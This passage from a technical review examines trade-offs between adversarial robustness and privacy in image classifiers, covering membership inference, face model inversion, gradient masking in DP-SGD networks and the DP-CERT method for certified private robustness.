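Later work suggests that the leak comes from overfitting rather than from robustness itself. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved for a simple Gaussian task that adversarial training can widen or narrow the gap between training and test loss, depending on the amount of data and the size of the attack. Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, reproduced the extra leakage on CIFAR-10, where it appeared after about 100 passes through the data. On Fashion-MNIST, their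 adversarially trained network had not overfitted and leaked less than the ordinary one. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio of test loss to training loss is a good guide to how well a much stronger membership attack works.

These comparisons probably understate the leakage, because Song and colleagues used one threshold for all examples. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that setting a separate threshold for each example makes the attack much stronger, although Hayes found that doing so changed average accuracy by less than half a point.

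If overfitting is the cause, making robustness carry over better to new images should reduce the leak. Song and colleagues tried this by penalising differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images. On the faces, robust accuracy on new images rose from 77.6% to 88.5%, while inference accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.7% and inference accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, but ordinary accuracy also fell by four points.

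Making the network report lower confidence also reduced the leak, but this is a weaker remedy because an attacker who sees all the class probabilities can largely undo the rescaling.

### Reconstructing faces

A different privacy attack, model inversion, searches for an image that a face classifier strongly associates with one person. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) found that several defences against this attack also made classifiers easier to fool. Across these defences, robust accuracy closely predicted how well the attack worked (R² = 0.95). They then reversed adversarial training so that a network relied on non-robust features, which people can't see. The share of reconstructions that a separate network matched to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%.

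This conflict may be harder to avoid than membership leakage, because a classifier that relies on visible features has to encode something about each person's appearance. But inversion is a poor measure of memorisation. Networks that had memorised their training images with random labels resisted it, while networks that had never seen over 97% of the pixels in each image were vulnerable. A defence against inversion may therefore give no protection against membership inference or extraction.

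### Robustness of privately trained networks

Training with DP-SGD also changes a network's robustness. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) reported that DP-SGD alters the boundaries between classes, and some private networks in that study seemed more robust than ordinary ones. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) found that this apparent robustness was probably due to gradient masking.

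In one study of small networks trained on MNIST digits, PGD stopped improving before it reached 100% success against some private networks, however many steps it took. An attack that needs no gradients was far more successful. Within an ℓ2 distance of 1, it fooled an ordinary network on 19.1% of images and a private one with noise multiplier 2 and clipping limit 10 on 98.3%. Many of the private network's gradients were zero and others were very large, so PGD could make little use of them.

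With the same noise multiplier and a clipping limit of 1, the attack succeeded on only 22.6% of images. The two private networks have the same privacy guarantee, but the network that failed had ten times as much noise in each update.

In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) found that such settings had an even larger effect on CIFAR-10. They trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, with ε = 2 for the private versions.

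| Training | Unaltered images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, tuned for accuracy | 92.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Private, tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Private and adversarial | 90.5% | 75.6% | 53.6% |
| Not private, tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| Not private, adversarial | 93.4% | 83.1% | 67.0% |

The first two rows differ only in the clipping limit and learning rate, neither of which affects the privacy guarantee. A developer who tunes a private model for accuracy alone could therefore lose nearly all of its robustness without noticing. The table also shows that a privately trained network can be at least as robust as an ordinarily trained one.

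It is less clear whether privacy actually improves robustness. All the attacks in these tests followed gradients, so the warning about masking applies. The advantage also largely disappeared when Bu and Zhang trained every layer of a network to detect smiles in photographs. At 2/255, the private version with ε = 2 scored 1.3% and the ordinary one 1.2%, although they had not carefully tuned either network for robustness.

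### Both guarantees in one model

Robustness and privacy guarantees are compatible in principle. A developer can apply randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over noisy inputs, to a privately trained classifier without revealing anything further about the training data. However, DP-SGD makes it harder to train a classifier that is accurate on noisy images.

*Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) introduces DP-CERT, a method for training private models with certified robustness. DP-CERT makes several noisy or adversarial copies of each training image and averages the gradients of the original and its copies. It then clips the average to length C and adds the usual privacy noise. Clipping the average limits each image's total contribution to C, so the extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. If the gradients were clipped separately and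 then added, one image could contribute several times C. On CIFAR-10, DP-CERT certified up to 2.5 times as many images as the best earlier method with the same privacy guarantee.

The same reasoning answers Thakkar and colleagues' concern that, in private adversarial training, many altered copies of one image might together reveal it. The standard privacy proof still holds if the program makes each copy from that image and the current weights alone, and clips its gradient as usual. In their tests, membership inference on CIFAR-10 fell to between 50% and 52%. But the network, trained from scratch with ε = 3, correctly classified only 43.1% of unaltered images and 24.4% under attack at 8/255.

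Bu and Zhang's private adversarial training did much better, with 90.5% and 53.6% at ε = 2, mainly because the network was pretrained on public images. Its privacy guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images, and its robustness was tested with attacks but not certified. A pretrained denoiser followed by a privately fine-tuned classifier could provide both certified robustness and a privacy guarantee, though the privacy guarantee would again cover only the fine-tuning data. Without public pretraining, none of these methods has combined a strong privacy guarantee with high robust accuracy on photographs. No theorem discussed here rules out that combination, and the experiments with better generalisation suggest that more data would help with both goals.
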